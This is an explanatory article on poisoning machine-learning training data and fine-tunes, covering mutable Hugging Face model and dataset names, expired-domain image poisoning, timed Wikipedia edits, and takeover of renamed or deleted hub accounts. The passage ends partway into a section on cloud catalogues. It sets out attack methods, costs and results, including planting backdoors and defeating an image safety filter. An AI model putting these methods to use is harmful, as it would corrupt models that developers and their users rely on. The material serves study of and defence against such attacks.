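# Poisoning training data and fine-tunes through datasets and models fetched by name

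## How training pipelines fetch data and models by name

A training pipeline is the chain of programs that turns data into a machine-learning model. Most pipelines download a model that somebody else has trained and a dataset that somebody else has collected, then train the model further for a narrower purpose, which is called fine-tuning. The downloads usually come from a registry, or hub, a site that stores models and datasets and serves them by name. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) compared five hubs in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. Hugging Face was by far the largest, with about 2.1 million models in January 2026.

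A training script refers to a model by a short name, typically of the form Author/ModelName. The name points to a location on a server, and the content there can change. The account behind the name can pass to a new owner, or the existing owner can upload a new file. On the open web, a domain can lapse and a stranger can buy it. The script stays the same in each case, but whoever controls the name at the time of download decides which files it receives.

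An attacker in that position can try to poison the training data by adding examples chosen to change what the trained model does. One common aim is to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in an image. Tests on ordinary inputs tend to miss it. The attacker can instead supply a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, with the backdoor already in them.

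Teams often have no single record of the names they depend on. Developers normally list code libraries in one manifest file, which a package manager uses to fetch them, but they record models less consistently. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that rely on pre-trained models for their core functions. Of these, 52.6% used more than one such model. Developers scattered the model names across source code, configuration files and README files, and only 21.2% of the projects documented their models anywhere outside the code.

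### One fine-tuning job and its fetches

Suppose a company that sells garden plants wants a model that captions photographs of plants. An engineer there writes a short fine-tuning script. The company and account names below are invented, but the functions come from Hugging Face's Python libraries.

The script first calls `load_dataset("fernhollow/plant-captions")`. The part before the slash is the namespace, the account under which a user or organisation publishes. The function finds data files in common formats in the repository, downloads them and returns a table. Each row holds a plain caption ("a tall purple flower") and the web address of a photograph. Whoever controls the fernhollow account can change what the name returns. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, the owner of a personal repository is the only user who can change it, and can also rename it or move it to an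 organisation. In practice, anyone with the account's password or access token can act as the owner. Hugging Face can also change the repository, since it runs the servers. Siddiq and colleagues note that the data can also be tampered with in the mirrors and proxies through which a company may route its downloads, or in the cache where a machine keeps files from earlier runs. This can change what the script receives without altering the original repository.

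The script then loads the base checkpoint, the saved weights from which fine-tuning starts. It calls `from_pretrained("northmoor/caption-base")`, and whoever controls the northmoor account decides what the call returns.

The third fetch has an extra step. The captions in the dataset are too plain for a plant catalogue, so the engineer uses a second model to rewrite them in botanical terms. A hobbyist has published an adapter for this under the name `sorrel/botany-adapter`. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a base model and doesn't work without it. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* gives the example of BERT, an older language model that takes about 420 MB on disk, while one kind of adapter for it takes about 260 KB. Developers therefore publish the adapter alone, with a configuration file that names the base. When `from_pretrained` finds such a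 file, it reads `base_model_name_or_path`, loads the model of that name and puts the adapter on top, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes.

The job therefore downloads a base model whose name the engineer never typed. The adapter's author chooses which base the configuration file names, and the base's owner controls what that name returns. The file has a field for an exact version of the base, but the field is empty in the BERT example in Hugging Face's documentation. When it is empty, fixing the adapter to one exact version does not fix the version of the base.

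Finally, the script downloads the photographs from the web addresses in the dataset. Each picture comes from whoever runs the web server at that address today, and neither the hub nor the person who compiled the list controls what that server sends. If the list covers 3,000 sites, up to 3,000 parties each decide a small part of the training data, and the engineer has probably never heard of any of them.

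### References that can move

Every name in this job is a mutable reference, meaning a name, URL, branch or tag whose content can change while the reference stays the same. An immutable reference can only return one exact version of the content.

Hub repositories offer both kinds because Hugging Face builds them on Git, the version-control system that most programmers use for source code. Git records each state of a repository as a commit, or revision, and labels it with a commit hash. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes. A commit hash is the same kind of fingerprint for a whole recorded state. A branch is a movable label for a commit. The default branch, `main`, points to the newest commit and moves forward each time the owner uploads something. The owner can also move a tag such as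 "v1.0", even though it looks more permanent.

Weights files run to many gigabytes and do not fit comfortably into Git. Under Git LFS, the large-file system that Hugging Face bought XetHub to replace, the repository holds a small pointer file in place of the weights. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* explains that the pointer contains the SHA-256 hash of the real file. The commit hash covers the pointer, so a commit also fixes the contents of the weights.

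The engineer's script gives a name but no revision, so the libraries default to `main`. For the auto classes of Transformers, the library behind `from_pretrained`, Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* lists "main" as the default for the `revision` argument, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit. Hugging Face's *Loading methods* gives the same default for `load_dataset`. The lower-level download function also takes the latest version of the main branch by default, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. A run in March and a run in June can therefore start from different weights even if the script hasn't changed. Requesting one exact revision instead is called pinning, and for a repository it takes one extra argument.

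The libraries resolve each request to an exact commit on every run. A reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* distinguishes the revision, which the caller requests, from the commit it resolves to during loading. The local cache records both. One folder maps `main` to a commit, and another holds the files under that commit's hash. An engineer who suspects a bad download can check the cache afterwards to see which version the job used. This doesn't work if the script streams a dataset, because in streaming mode `load_dataset` reads rows during training and stores nothing on disk.

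Some files on the hub have no immutable reference. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) introduced storage buckets for files that change often, such as the intermediate checkpoints of a training run. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* describes them as non-versioned, so a new file overwrites the old one in place and a deleted file can't be recovered. The company recommends ordinary repositories for finished work. But `load_dataset` also accepts bucket paths, and a script that uses one has no revision to pin.

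The same is true of the photographs in the plant job, because a web address has no commit hash. Pinning the dataset to one commit would freeze the list of addresses, but the pictures at those addresses could still change. The engineer can, however, compare each downloaded file with a hash that someone recorded earlier. A match shows that the bytes are unchanged, but not who made them or whether they were harmless to begin with. A signature addresses origin, because it is a cryptographic statement that the holder of a key or identity vouched for the exact content.

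### Running code and changing a model

A hijacked fetch can run the attacker's code on the machine that loads the download, or it can supply data or weights that change what a model learns or does. Most of the protections that hubs and libraries have built guard against malicious code.

A weights file can contain code. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to build models, traditionally saved weights with pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data. Python runs those instructions when it opens the file. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier studies that found pickle models in the wild that opened remote shells or stole credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, `from_pretrained` now loads weights in safetensors, a safer format, whenever the repository includes them in that format.

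A model repository can also openly include code, as Python files beside the weights. A library can rebuild a standard model from a configuration file, but a model with a new kind of component needs code to describe it, which its developers put in the repository. Transformers runs this code only if the caller sets `trust_remote_code=True`, and the code then has the full privileges of the user's own programs. Siddiq and colleagues at one point give `True` as an example of a default that users rely on, but Hugging Face's documentation gives the default as `False`. The documentation advises users to switch the option on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. It also suggests requesting a specific commit, since the owner may change the code later.

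To estimate how many models need the option, Siddiq and colleagues collected the metadata of 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face and counted those with a custom-code tag or file names that indicate custom code. They found 36,697, or 1.74%. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two other large hubs. It was 100% on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, which hold 26 and 16 repositories respectively. These figures count repositories, not downloads, so they may well understate how often people run such code. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 led to many new repositories.

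Very little of this code seems to be hostile. Siddiq and colleagues ran a signature scanner that flagged 6.98% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face, but 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format, and most of the other leading matches concerned virtual machines. They read the results as traces of unusual files rather than clear evidence of malware. Their study measured exposure, finding tens of thousands of repositories whose users have agreed, or must agree, to run whatever Python the repository contains.

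In more than 600 developer discussions, the same researchers found users who misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Some thought the option only allowed metadata to be loaded. Others confused it with pinning and believed that setting a revision would switch trust on, or the reverse. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs that comprehensively and automatically scanned every upload, using tools that look for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords. Its verified badges confirm an organisation's identity but do not certify its files. None of the five hubs offered comprehensive sandboxing for custom code at loading time.

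Loading a dataset by name mostly no longer runs code from its repository. Dataset repositories could once include a loading script, which `load_dataset` would run. Version 4.0.0 of the `datasets` library removed this feature, and some datasets stopped loading as a result. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported this failure for GAIA, a test set for AI assistants that still relied on a script. The current documentation of `load_dataset` lists no remote-code option, but pipelines that use an older version of the library can still run these scripts.

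None of this protects against poisoning. Safetensors stores weights as plain numbers, with nothing for Python to execute, and the remote-code setting controls whether the repository's Python files run. Neither affects how the weights make the model behave. Hugging Face's adapter documentation says that the safetensors and pickle versions of a file hold the same parameters and are interchangeable, so converting a backdoored checkpoint to safetensors doesn't remove the backdoor.

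Someone who took over the fernhollow account could also alter the data, for example by swapping the names "foxglove" and "comfrey" in a few hundred captions. Foxglove is poisonous, and people mistake its leaves for those of comfrey before it flowers. The altered file would still contain text and web addresses, so a malware scanner would find no malware in it. The company's model might then learn to label foxglove as comfrey.

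An attacker whose code runs on the training machine can also poison the model by rewriting the data and weights there, but the ability to alter captions alone doesn't give an attacker control of the machine.

Poisoning is also harder to demonstrate than code execution. A researcher who has gained control of a name can demonstrate code execution with a harmless command that reports back from the machine that ran it. To demonstrate poisoning, someone has to train a model on the substituted material and measure what the model does. Control of the name shows that the altered captions would have arrived, but only a training experiment can show whether a few hundred of them among millions would have changed the model.

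## Expired domains and timed edits in web-scale datasets

The photographs in the plant job came from web addresses, and whoever ran the server behind each address controlled what it sent. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied the same weakness in some of the largest public datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They bought expired domains to see whether anyone still requested pictures from them. In a separate experiment, they replaced pictures in their own copy of a dataset and trained a model on it. Their paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

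In hundreds of earlier papers, researchers had assumed that an attacker could already edit the training data and studied what that attacker could do to a model. Carlini's team asked how the attacker would get poisoned examples into the data, and described two ways. Split-view poisoning means serving downloaders different content from what the dataset's maker saw at the same URL, which requires lasting control of that URL. Frontrunning poisoning means editing a page just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot keeps the edit even if somebody soon reverts it. A few minutes of access to a page that anyone can edit may be enough.

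### Lists of addresses instead of pictures

Most large image datasets contain links to images rather than the images. LAION-5B, from the non-profit organisation LAION, is a list of more than five billion web addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and anyone hosting copies would also have to deal with copyright and privacy. Smaller datasets do this too. According to *Theia* (2026), the makers of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs, released only addresses and labels because of copyright and bandwidth.

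Some dataset maintainers host the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) keeps an archive of all its images, which is possible because its maintainers understand them to be in the public domain. The paper notes that a list of links would need regular monitoring to be as stable as an archive.

The captions in a list like LAION's come from the web pages where a crawler found the images. The crawler copied the text once, and the maintainer published it as part of the list, so anyone who downloads the dataset today gets an old caption and a current picture. The picture may no longer match the caption at all, or it may be gone. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, another very large list of this kind, and could still search the captions for passport and driving-licence details after the matching pictures had stopped downloading.

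Domains are leased, and once the holder of one stops paying, anyone else can take it over. Suppose a garden club hosted a photograph of a foxglove, and the plant company's dataset lists the photograph's address with the caption "foxglove in flower". If the club dissolves and its domain lapses, a stranger who buys the domain can answer requests for that address with any picture, including one of comfrey. The caption will still read "foxglove in flower", because it is stored in the dataset, and the buyer can't edit the dataset or add addresses to it.

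The buyer controls what the domain serves until the registration expires, so they don't need to know when someone will next download the dataset. People who downloaded it before the purchase are unaffected. The buyer also replaces the images after any checks by the maintainer. For example, LAION filtered LAION-400M with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, but this only checked the images that were online when LAION built the list.

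Ordinary download tools are not designed to notice when the new owner of an expired domain replaces its images. The *Theia* team built a downloader that checks whether each file is complete, rejects error pages saved as images, and replaces every dead link with a new address until it has 100,000 images. If a new owner revives a lapsed address, the link is no longer dead, and the downloader would accept an intact picture of the wrong plant.

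### What the domains cost

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May and once in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and an expired domain as buyable if a registrar was offering it for sale in August. They excluded domains held by squatters, who tend to make a purchase slow and expensive. They later added three datasets released after the first version of their paper. The table gives their results, with the share of images that $1,000 would have bought.

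| Dataset | Released | Images listed (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF (added later) | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | at least 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb (added later) | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% |
| OBELISC (added later) | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% |
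| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

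About 2.9 million of the LAION-400M addresses pointed to expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 200,000 of those addresses. Older datasets tend to have larger expired shares because their domains have had longer to lapse, although COYO-700M had a larger expired share in 2022 than the older LAION-400M. FaceScrub had the highest buyable share in the table, but this came to about 600 pictures, while COYO-700M's 0.10% was almost 750,000.

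COYO-700M was vulnerable to poisoning on the day it was released, 30 August 2022. The team was writing the paper at the time, and found that same day that an attacker could control 0.1% of the dataset's images by buying expired domains for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the list of images, long enough for some of the first domains to expire before anyone could download it.

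People usually quote the paper's $60 figure, which at July 2023 prices would have bought a year's control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. The team used 0.01% as a yardstick because earlier poisoning experiments had often succeeded with about that share of the data.

These prices and shares are now three to four years old. Newer studies confirm that links keep dying, but they don't separate expired domains from other failures. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), a crawl of the DataComp list retrieved 76.1% of the images, which implies that nearly 90 million addresses returned nothing usable. The *Common Pool* audit checked 1,000 failed addresses and found archived copies for 21.3% of them, mostly from before 2022. A download can also fail because the owner deleted the picture or the site blocked the crawler, so neither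 figure gives the share of addresses whose domains a stranger could buy.

Attackers buying expired domains are less of a threat to datasets built from a few big platforms. LAION built BVD, its newest large dataset, by extracting 1.3 billion video URLs and downloading about 80 million videos from YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. An attacker is unlikely to be able to buy any of those domains.

### Who was still downloading

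An attacker gains nothing from buying an expired domain if everyone who wants the dataset already has a copy. To find out how often people still downloaded the images, Carlini's team bought six expired domains for each of the ten datasets: the three available domains with the most images and three others chosen at random. In his workshop talk *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini said the team controlled 0.01% of each dataset.

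The researchers' server logged requests for twelve months from August 2022 and answered each request for a picture with a "not found" error, so downloaders received no picture, just as they would have from the dead site. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but no one accepted.

About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers and other visitors. The team counted an IP address as a dataset downloader only if it passed two tests. First, it had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six. Second, at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for images in the dataset. Of the 2,401 IP addresses that requested images from Conceptual Captions 3M in a month, only 64 passed both tests, but these 64 made more than half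 of the requests.

By this measure the team counted over 800 downloads in six months. The true number was probably higher, because the first test would have excluded anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses or fetched only a subset of a dataset. Subsets are common for the billion-image lists. LAION-Aesthetics, for instance, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, so a bad URL in the parent list can end up in the smaller one.

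Two details in the logs support the count. The lists are in random order, yet most downloaders of Conceptual 12M requested images in exactly that order, which is hard to explain unless they were working through the list. Also, 77% of the traffic carried a browser label hardcoded in img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such datasets.

The logs are good evidence that people would have received whatever the owner of the domains chose to send, but they don't record what the downloaders did next. Some of the 800 may have trained models, and others may have deleted the files. The team recorded only a hash of each IP address and did not try to identify anyone.

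### A training run with replaced pictures

To test whether such replacements would change a model, the researchers trained a version of CLIP on LAION-400M. They made the replacements in their own copy of the dataset to avoid serving poisoned pictures to other people. CLIP learns from pictures paired with captions. Training gives each picture and each text a position in a shared numerical space and moves paired items closer together. The trained model can then label a new picture by finding the label whose text is nearest to it.

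A domain buyer can't control the captions, which earlier attacks of this kind had assumed the attacker could write, so the team used captions that already contained a useful word. They chose ten labels from ImageNet, a standard set of image categories. For "apple", they took 1,000 captions that mentioned apples and whose pictures were on domains that could be bought, then replaced every picture with the same unrelated one. The attack succeeded if the trained model called that picture an apple. It worked for six of the ten labels.

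In the same run, the team targeted the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter uses CLIP to compare a picture with a list of sexual and otherwise unsafe concepts, and flags the picture if it is too close to one. The team took ten harmless pictures and paired each with 1,000 captions that LAION's metadata had marked as unsafe. The filter then flagged about nine in ten of the harmless pictures.

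Each target took 1,000 replacements out of 408 million images, or about 0.00025% of the dataset. (The paper's appendix gives a figure ten times smaller, which must be a slip.) The $60 purchase would have covered 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images. That is about forty times the number needed for one target, and roughly twice the 20,000 or so replaced for all twenty targets in the experiment.

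The $60 buys the cheapest images, whatever their captions. An attacker who wants the model to see an apple needs images with captions about apples, and the domains that host them may cost more, so the experiment would not necessarily have cost $30. The team allowed up to $1,000 for the ten labels and up to another $1,000 for the safety filter. These sums are still small, and they are a better guide to the price of a targeted attack.

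The success rates are rough. With ten targets, a 95% confidence interval for six successes runs from about 26% to 88%, and all the targets shared one training run because CLIP takes a lot of compute to retrain. Each success taught the model a wrong label for only one picture, which had appeared a thousand times in training. The team didn't test whether other pictures of the same thing also got the wrong label. The run also didn't plant a backdoor, so no trigger would make the model misclassify other pictures.

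The logs show that real downloaders contacted domains the team controlled, and the experiment showed, on a private copy of the dataset, that replacing pictures can change a model. Together these come close to a full attack, but the team never sent anyone a poisoned picture.

The symposium's reviewers accepted the paper but objected that it exposed no new flaw, because the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that this protection had been missing from every large dataset of the past decade, and that three more had come out without it after they published. The reply seems fair, because software developers have long known how to check downloads but dataset maintainers mostly hadn't asked for such checks. After the team contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began to offer hashes of their images.

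### Looking for a real attack

Some of these datasets had been vulnerable to domain purchases for years, so the team also checked whether anyone had tried the attack. They looked for domains that had changed both owners and images since the dataset was released.

The original pictures from Conceptual Captions 3M were available for comparison. A check of every domain with more than ten images showed that a squatter had bought one of them. That domain answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. A stricter comparison that counted any altered byte as a change turned up two more domains. Both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse for a while and had re-encoded the pictures. The squatter's domain is a small example of unplanned split-view content. Anyone who downloaded the dataset at that time would have received the advertisement paired with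 each of the domain's captions.

LAION-400M was much harder to search because nobody had kept the original images. The team instead compared CLIP's numerical summaries of them with images it downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images, about 45% of the dataset, had changed, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

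That result is weaker than it may sound. A few thousand domains are about 0.1% of those with changes, and an attacker who needed 1,000 pictures for one target wouldn't necessarily rank among the 700 most altered. An attacker trying to avoid detection could also choose pictures whose summaries stayed close to the originals. The search covered two of the ten datasets, ended in August 2022, and checked only for changes of ownership, so it would have missed an owner who swapped the pictures or an intruder who broke into the server. The team concluded that they had no evidence of an attack, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

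LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported links to child sexual abuse material in it. LAION then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs (LAION, 2024). The clean-up used hashes that LAION had computed in early 2023, because of Carlini's study, to keep false images out. LAION matched these hashes against lists of known illegal images and removed 2,236 links as a result.

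Three LAION-5B rows in the table above therefore describe lists that LAION no longer offers, although copies surely survive. A June 2026 copy of the Hugging Face page for the English part of LAION's cleaned dataset shows 4,269 downloads in the preceding month. Those are downloads of the list, so they can't be compared with the 800 that Carlini's team counted, which were attempts to fetch the pictures.

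### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Unlike expired domains, Wikipedia articles aren't for sale, but anyone can edit them. Other editors usually revert vandalism quickly. In the edit history that Carlini and colleagues studied, about half of the reversions came within five minutes, though a few took so long that the average was about two and a half hours.

Wikipedia forbids crawlers to scrape the live site, so training sets usually draw on dumps, which are snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, publishes. If a bad edit is live when the snapshot process copies the page, the edit stays in that snapshot for good, even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

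Few malicious Wikipedia edits made at random times would last until a snapshot copied them. An attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article has much better odds. In 2022, Wikimedia took snapshots of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in a regular way. Carlini's team found that public information was enough to predict when a given article would be copied, on average to within about an hour. Around 32% of reversions took longer than that.

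The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia, because they thought it would be wrong to experiment on its volunteers. They used records of all edits from January 2021 to June 2022, identified reversions by the wording of the edit comments, and measured how long each reverted edit had stood. An attempt could fail because the edit came after the snapshot had copied the article, or because an editor reverted it before the article was copied. Allowing for both, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles.

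The estimate is an average over articles. If someone made one timed edit to each Wikipedia article, about one in fifteen of those edits would end up in the snapshot. The team meant this figure to be cautious. When they were unsure when the snapshot process had copied an article, they assumed the time that was worse for the attacker, and they allowed only one attempt per article. But they also made two choices that raise the estimate: they picked the best timing with hindsight, and they ignored Wikipedia's measures against people who make many bad edits.

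The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when a page will be copied. The method also gives very low estimates for some small Wikipedias with few edits, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones. These estimates may reflect a lack of data more than good protection, because it is hard to tell from so few edits when the process copied a page.

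Carlini's team doubted that anyone would poison as much as 6.5% of the English Wikipedia in practice, because an attacker would have to attempt edits on all of it, and Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks the IP addresses of vandals. The realistic danger is an attack on a few chosen articles. Even there, timing an edit to a snapshot is useful only if somebody will notice the edit and revert it. A false statement that looks plausible may stay up for months and enter every snapshot in that time without any special timing.

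The effect of a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, the older language model from the adapter example, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection of text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. If 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents were poisoned, they would make up about 0.004% of the corpus. Even a small percentage isn't reassuring in itself, because later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share. Models for other languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia, and the multilingual version of BERT was trained on Wikipedia alone.

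Graf and colleagues also object that earlier work ignored how developers process web pages before training, when they extract the text and filter out most of it. To measure how much survives, Graf's team simulated comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without posting anything on live sites. They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and the filters then passed 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750.

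Carlini's 6.5% doesn't account for such filtering. Quality filters probably remove a smaller share of Wikipedia articles than of comment pages, so the loss would be smaller, but 6.5% still isn't the share that reaches a model. Graf's result is still a concern overall. One page in 750 across Common Crawl is about twice Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3, and a comment can stay on a neglected site for years, so the attacker doesn't need to predict when the crawler will come.

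### Making snapshots harder to time

Carlini's team proposed two changes to how Wikimedia takes snapshots. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Attackers would then not know when an article would be copied, and they would have to keep a bad edit in place the whole time to be sure it was included. If the snapshot took 24 hours and a bad edit survived for 2.5 hours on average, the snapshot would include the edit about 10.5% of the time.

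The 10.5% is higher than the 6.5% that the team estimated without any defence because the 6.5% is a deliberate lower bound, with every uncertainty counted against the attacker, while the 10.5% is a plain average. A fairer comparison is with the 32% of reversions that take more than an hour, which is roughly the attacker's chance without a defence if the predictions are as good as they seem. On that basis, random order would cut the success rate to about a third of what it would be without the defence.

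The other proposal is to hold each snapshot back before release. Wikimedia would copy an article, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. A one-day wait would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from about 50% to 90%. Only trusted moderators' corrections would be applied, since an attacker might otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

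The waiting period seems better because it removes bad edits even if the attacker's timing was perfect. Random order does nothing about an edit that is live when the article is captured, and it loses much of its value if the attacker has many accounts and restores the edit after each reversion. Both proposals depend on somebody noticing the edit. They would help least with articles that get little attention and languages with few moderators, and they would not stop a change that looks correct to human readers.

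Neither defense works for Common Crawl, because it has no moderators to wait for and a web page can change completely between two visits for legitimate reasons. The team suggested that trainers might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites, but left the details to others.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. In January 2026 the foundation decided to stop the mid-month snapshot and publish the output of a new export system, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. A maintainer replying to a complaint from The Anome in *SQL metadata files problem* confirmed that the database files now come out only on the 1st of the month. This halves the number of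 snapshots an attacker can target, but the date of the remaining one is still public, and the decision did not introduce a random export order or a waiting period.

The new system also collects edits continuously, then checks its records against Wikipedia's database, daily for recent edits and monthly for the full history, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*. The 6.5% estimate assumed a single pass through the articles, so it doesn't apply to these files. Only a new measurement would show whether a last-minute edit now has a better or worse chance.

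The older system is still available. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* advises users to move from the old XML dumps to the new exports. But when users asked on the task tracker about the file with the current text of all articles, a common starting point for training sets, a developer said there was no plan to remove it from the old system. Trainers can also bypass the dumps and use the Wikipedia dataset that Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, publishes on Hugging Face. Wikimedia Enterprise last updated this dataset in May 2026, and it loads by name like any other.

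The new exports come with SHA-256 hashes, which a developer added in 2025 under the Wikimedia Phabricator task *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A matching hash doesn't rule out a bad edit that was live when Wikimedia made the export.

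## Renamed and deleted accounts on Hugging Face

When an organisation renames or deletes its Hugging Face account, somebody else may be able to register the old name, much as they could buy an expired domain. Scripts that still use the name will then fetch whatever the new holder publishes there. This is called namespace reuse, and it can give an attacker far more control than an expired domain, whose buyer controls only some of the pictures in a large dataset and none of the captions. The new holder of an account name controls every file in any repository they create under it, so they could replace all the rows of a dataset or all the weights of a model.

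Two security teams have shown that such takeovers work. Legit Security described the attack for renamed accounts in October 2023 and called it AIJacking. In September 2025 Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, extended it to deleted accounts and used it to run code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

### Renamed accounts

Suppose the plant company's base model comes from an account called northmoor, and its owners rename the account northmoor-labs. Hugging Face then redirects requests for `northmoor/caption-base` to the new name. The engineer's script keeps working, so nobody at the company has reason to edit it. But the redirect lasts only until somebody takes over the old name. If a stranger registers northmoor and publishes a model called caption-base, the unchanged script downloads the stranger's model.

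Legit Security's researchers first renamed an account of their own, saw that requests for the old name went to the new one, and found that the old name was open for registration. They also published a video in which they hijacked an existing model and inserted malicious code.

Legit Security's main example was ai-forever, an account formerly called sberbank-ai. Legit Security was able to take over the old name. The models under ai-forever had more than 250,000 downloads in total. People usually repeat this figure, but it measures the models' popularity, not how many people were exposed. A takeover would have reached only those who still used the old name, and Legit Security didn't publish a count of them.

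The researchers found "tens of accounts" open to the same takeover. They suspected the real number was much higher, because the historical records they searched were incomplete.

Old names can also remain in files that nobody at the company wrote, such as an old adapter's configuration file. The library that loads the adapter may still request `northmoor/caption-base` after the engineer has updated every name in the script.

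Redirects have not always worked this smoothly. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *How to change your username* mentions a 2022 bug report about models that had moved from the account KB to KBLab. The old name worked in a browser and with Git, but `from_pretrained` failed. Developers fixed a related fault in the download library in August 2022. The fix clearly helped users, but when a redirect works, they no longer see a failed download that would alert them to an out-of-date name.

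### Deleted accounts

Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that Hugging Face makes a deleted account's name available for anyone to register. What users notice depends on what the owner did with the models before the account was deleted.

If the owner deletes both the account and its models, requests for the models return a "not found" error. The plant company's job would stop, and the engineer would probably look for the cause. The error disappears if a stranger registers the account name and creates a model with the same name as the old one. A team that has been waiting for the model to come back may think an outage has ended. If the job runs only twice a year, the team may never see the error.

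The owner may instead transfer the models to another account before deleting the old one, for example after one company buys another. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name, as it does after a rename, and the job keeps running. If a stranger later takes the old name, the redirect stops and the job downloads the stranger's model instead. The engineer sees no error at any point, so a transfer is the more dangerous case for anyone who relies on failures to reveal a problem.

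People with the right permissions can move a Hugging Face repository from one organisation to another while both accounts continue to exist. The move alone doesn't let a stranger publish under the old organisation's name, because that organisation still holds it. The risk begins when the organisation gives up the account name.

Saraf and Balassiano then searched public code on GitHub for references to Hugging Face models whose authors' account names were free to register. They found such references in thousands of repositories, including several well-known projects. Some of the models had disappeared, but others had only moved, so some of the projects still worked normally.

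Legit Security counted accounts, while Unit 42 counted projects that refer to them. A single abandoned account can appear in hundreds of projects, so the two counts don't show that the number of free names had grown from tens to thousands since 2023. Unit 42 gave no exact figure and didn't measure how often people run the code. It found reusable names in documentation, example notebooks and default settings. An old notebook that nobody opens is a much smaller risk than a default in a popular tool, which can affect users who have never seen the name.

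### Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues

Cloud companies offer catalogues of models that customers can deploy in a few steps. Many of the models come from Hugging Face, so a customer can depend on a Hugging Face account name without visiting the site.

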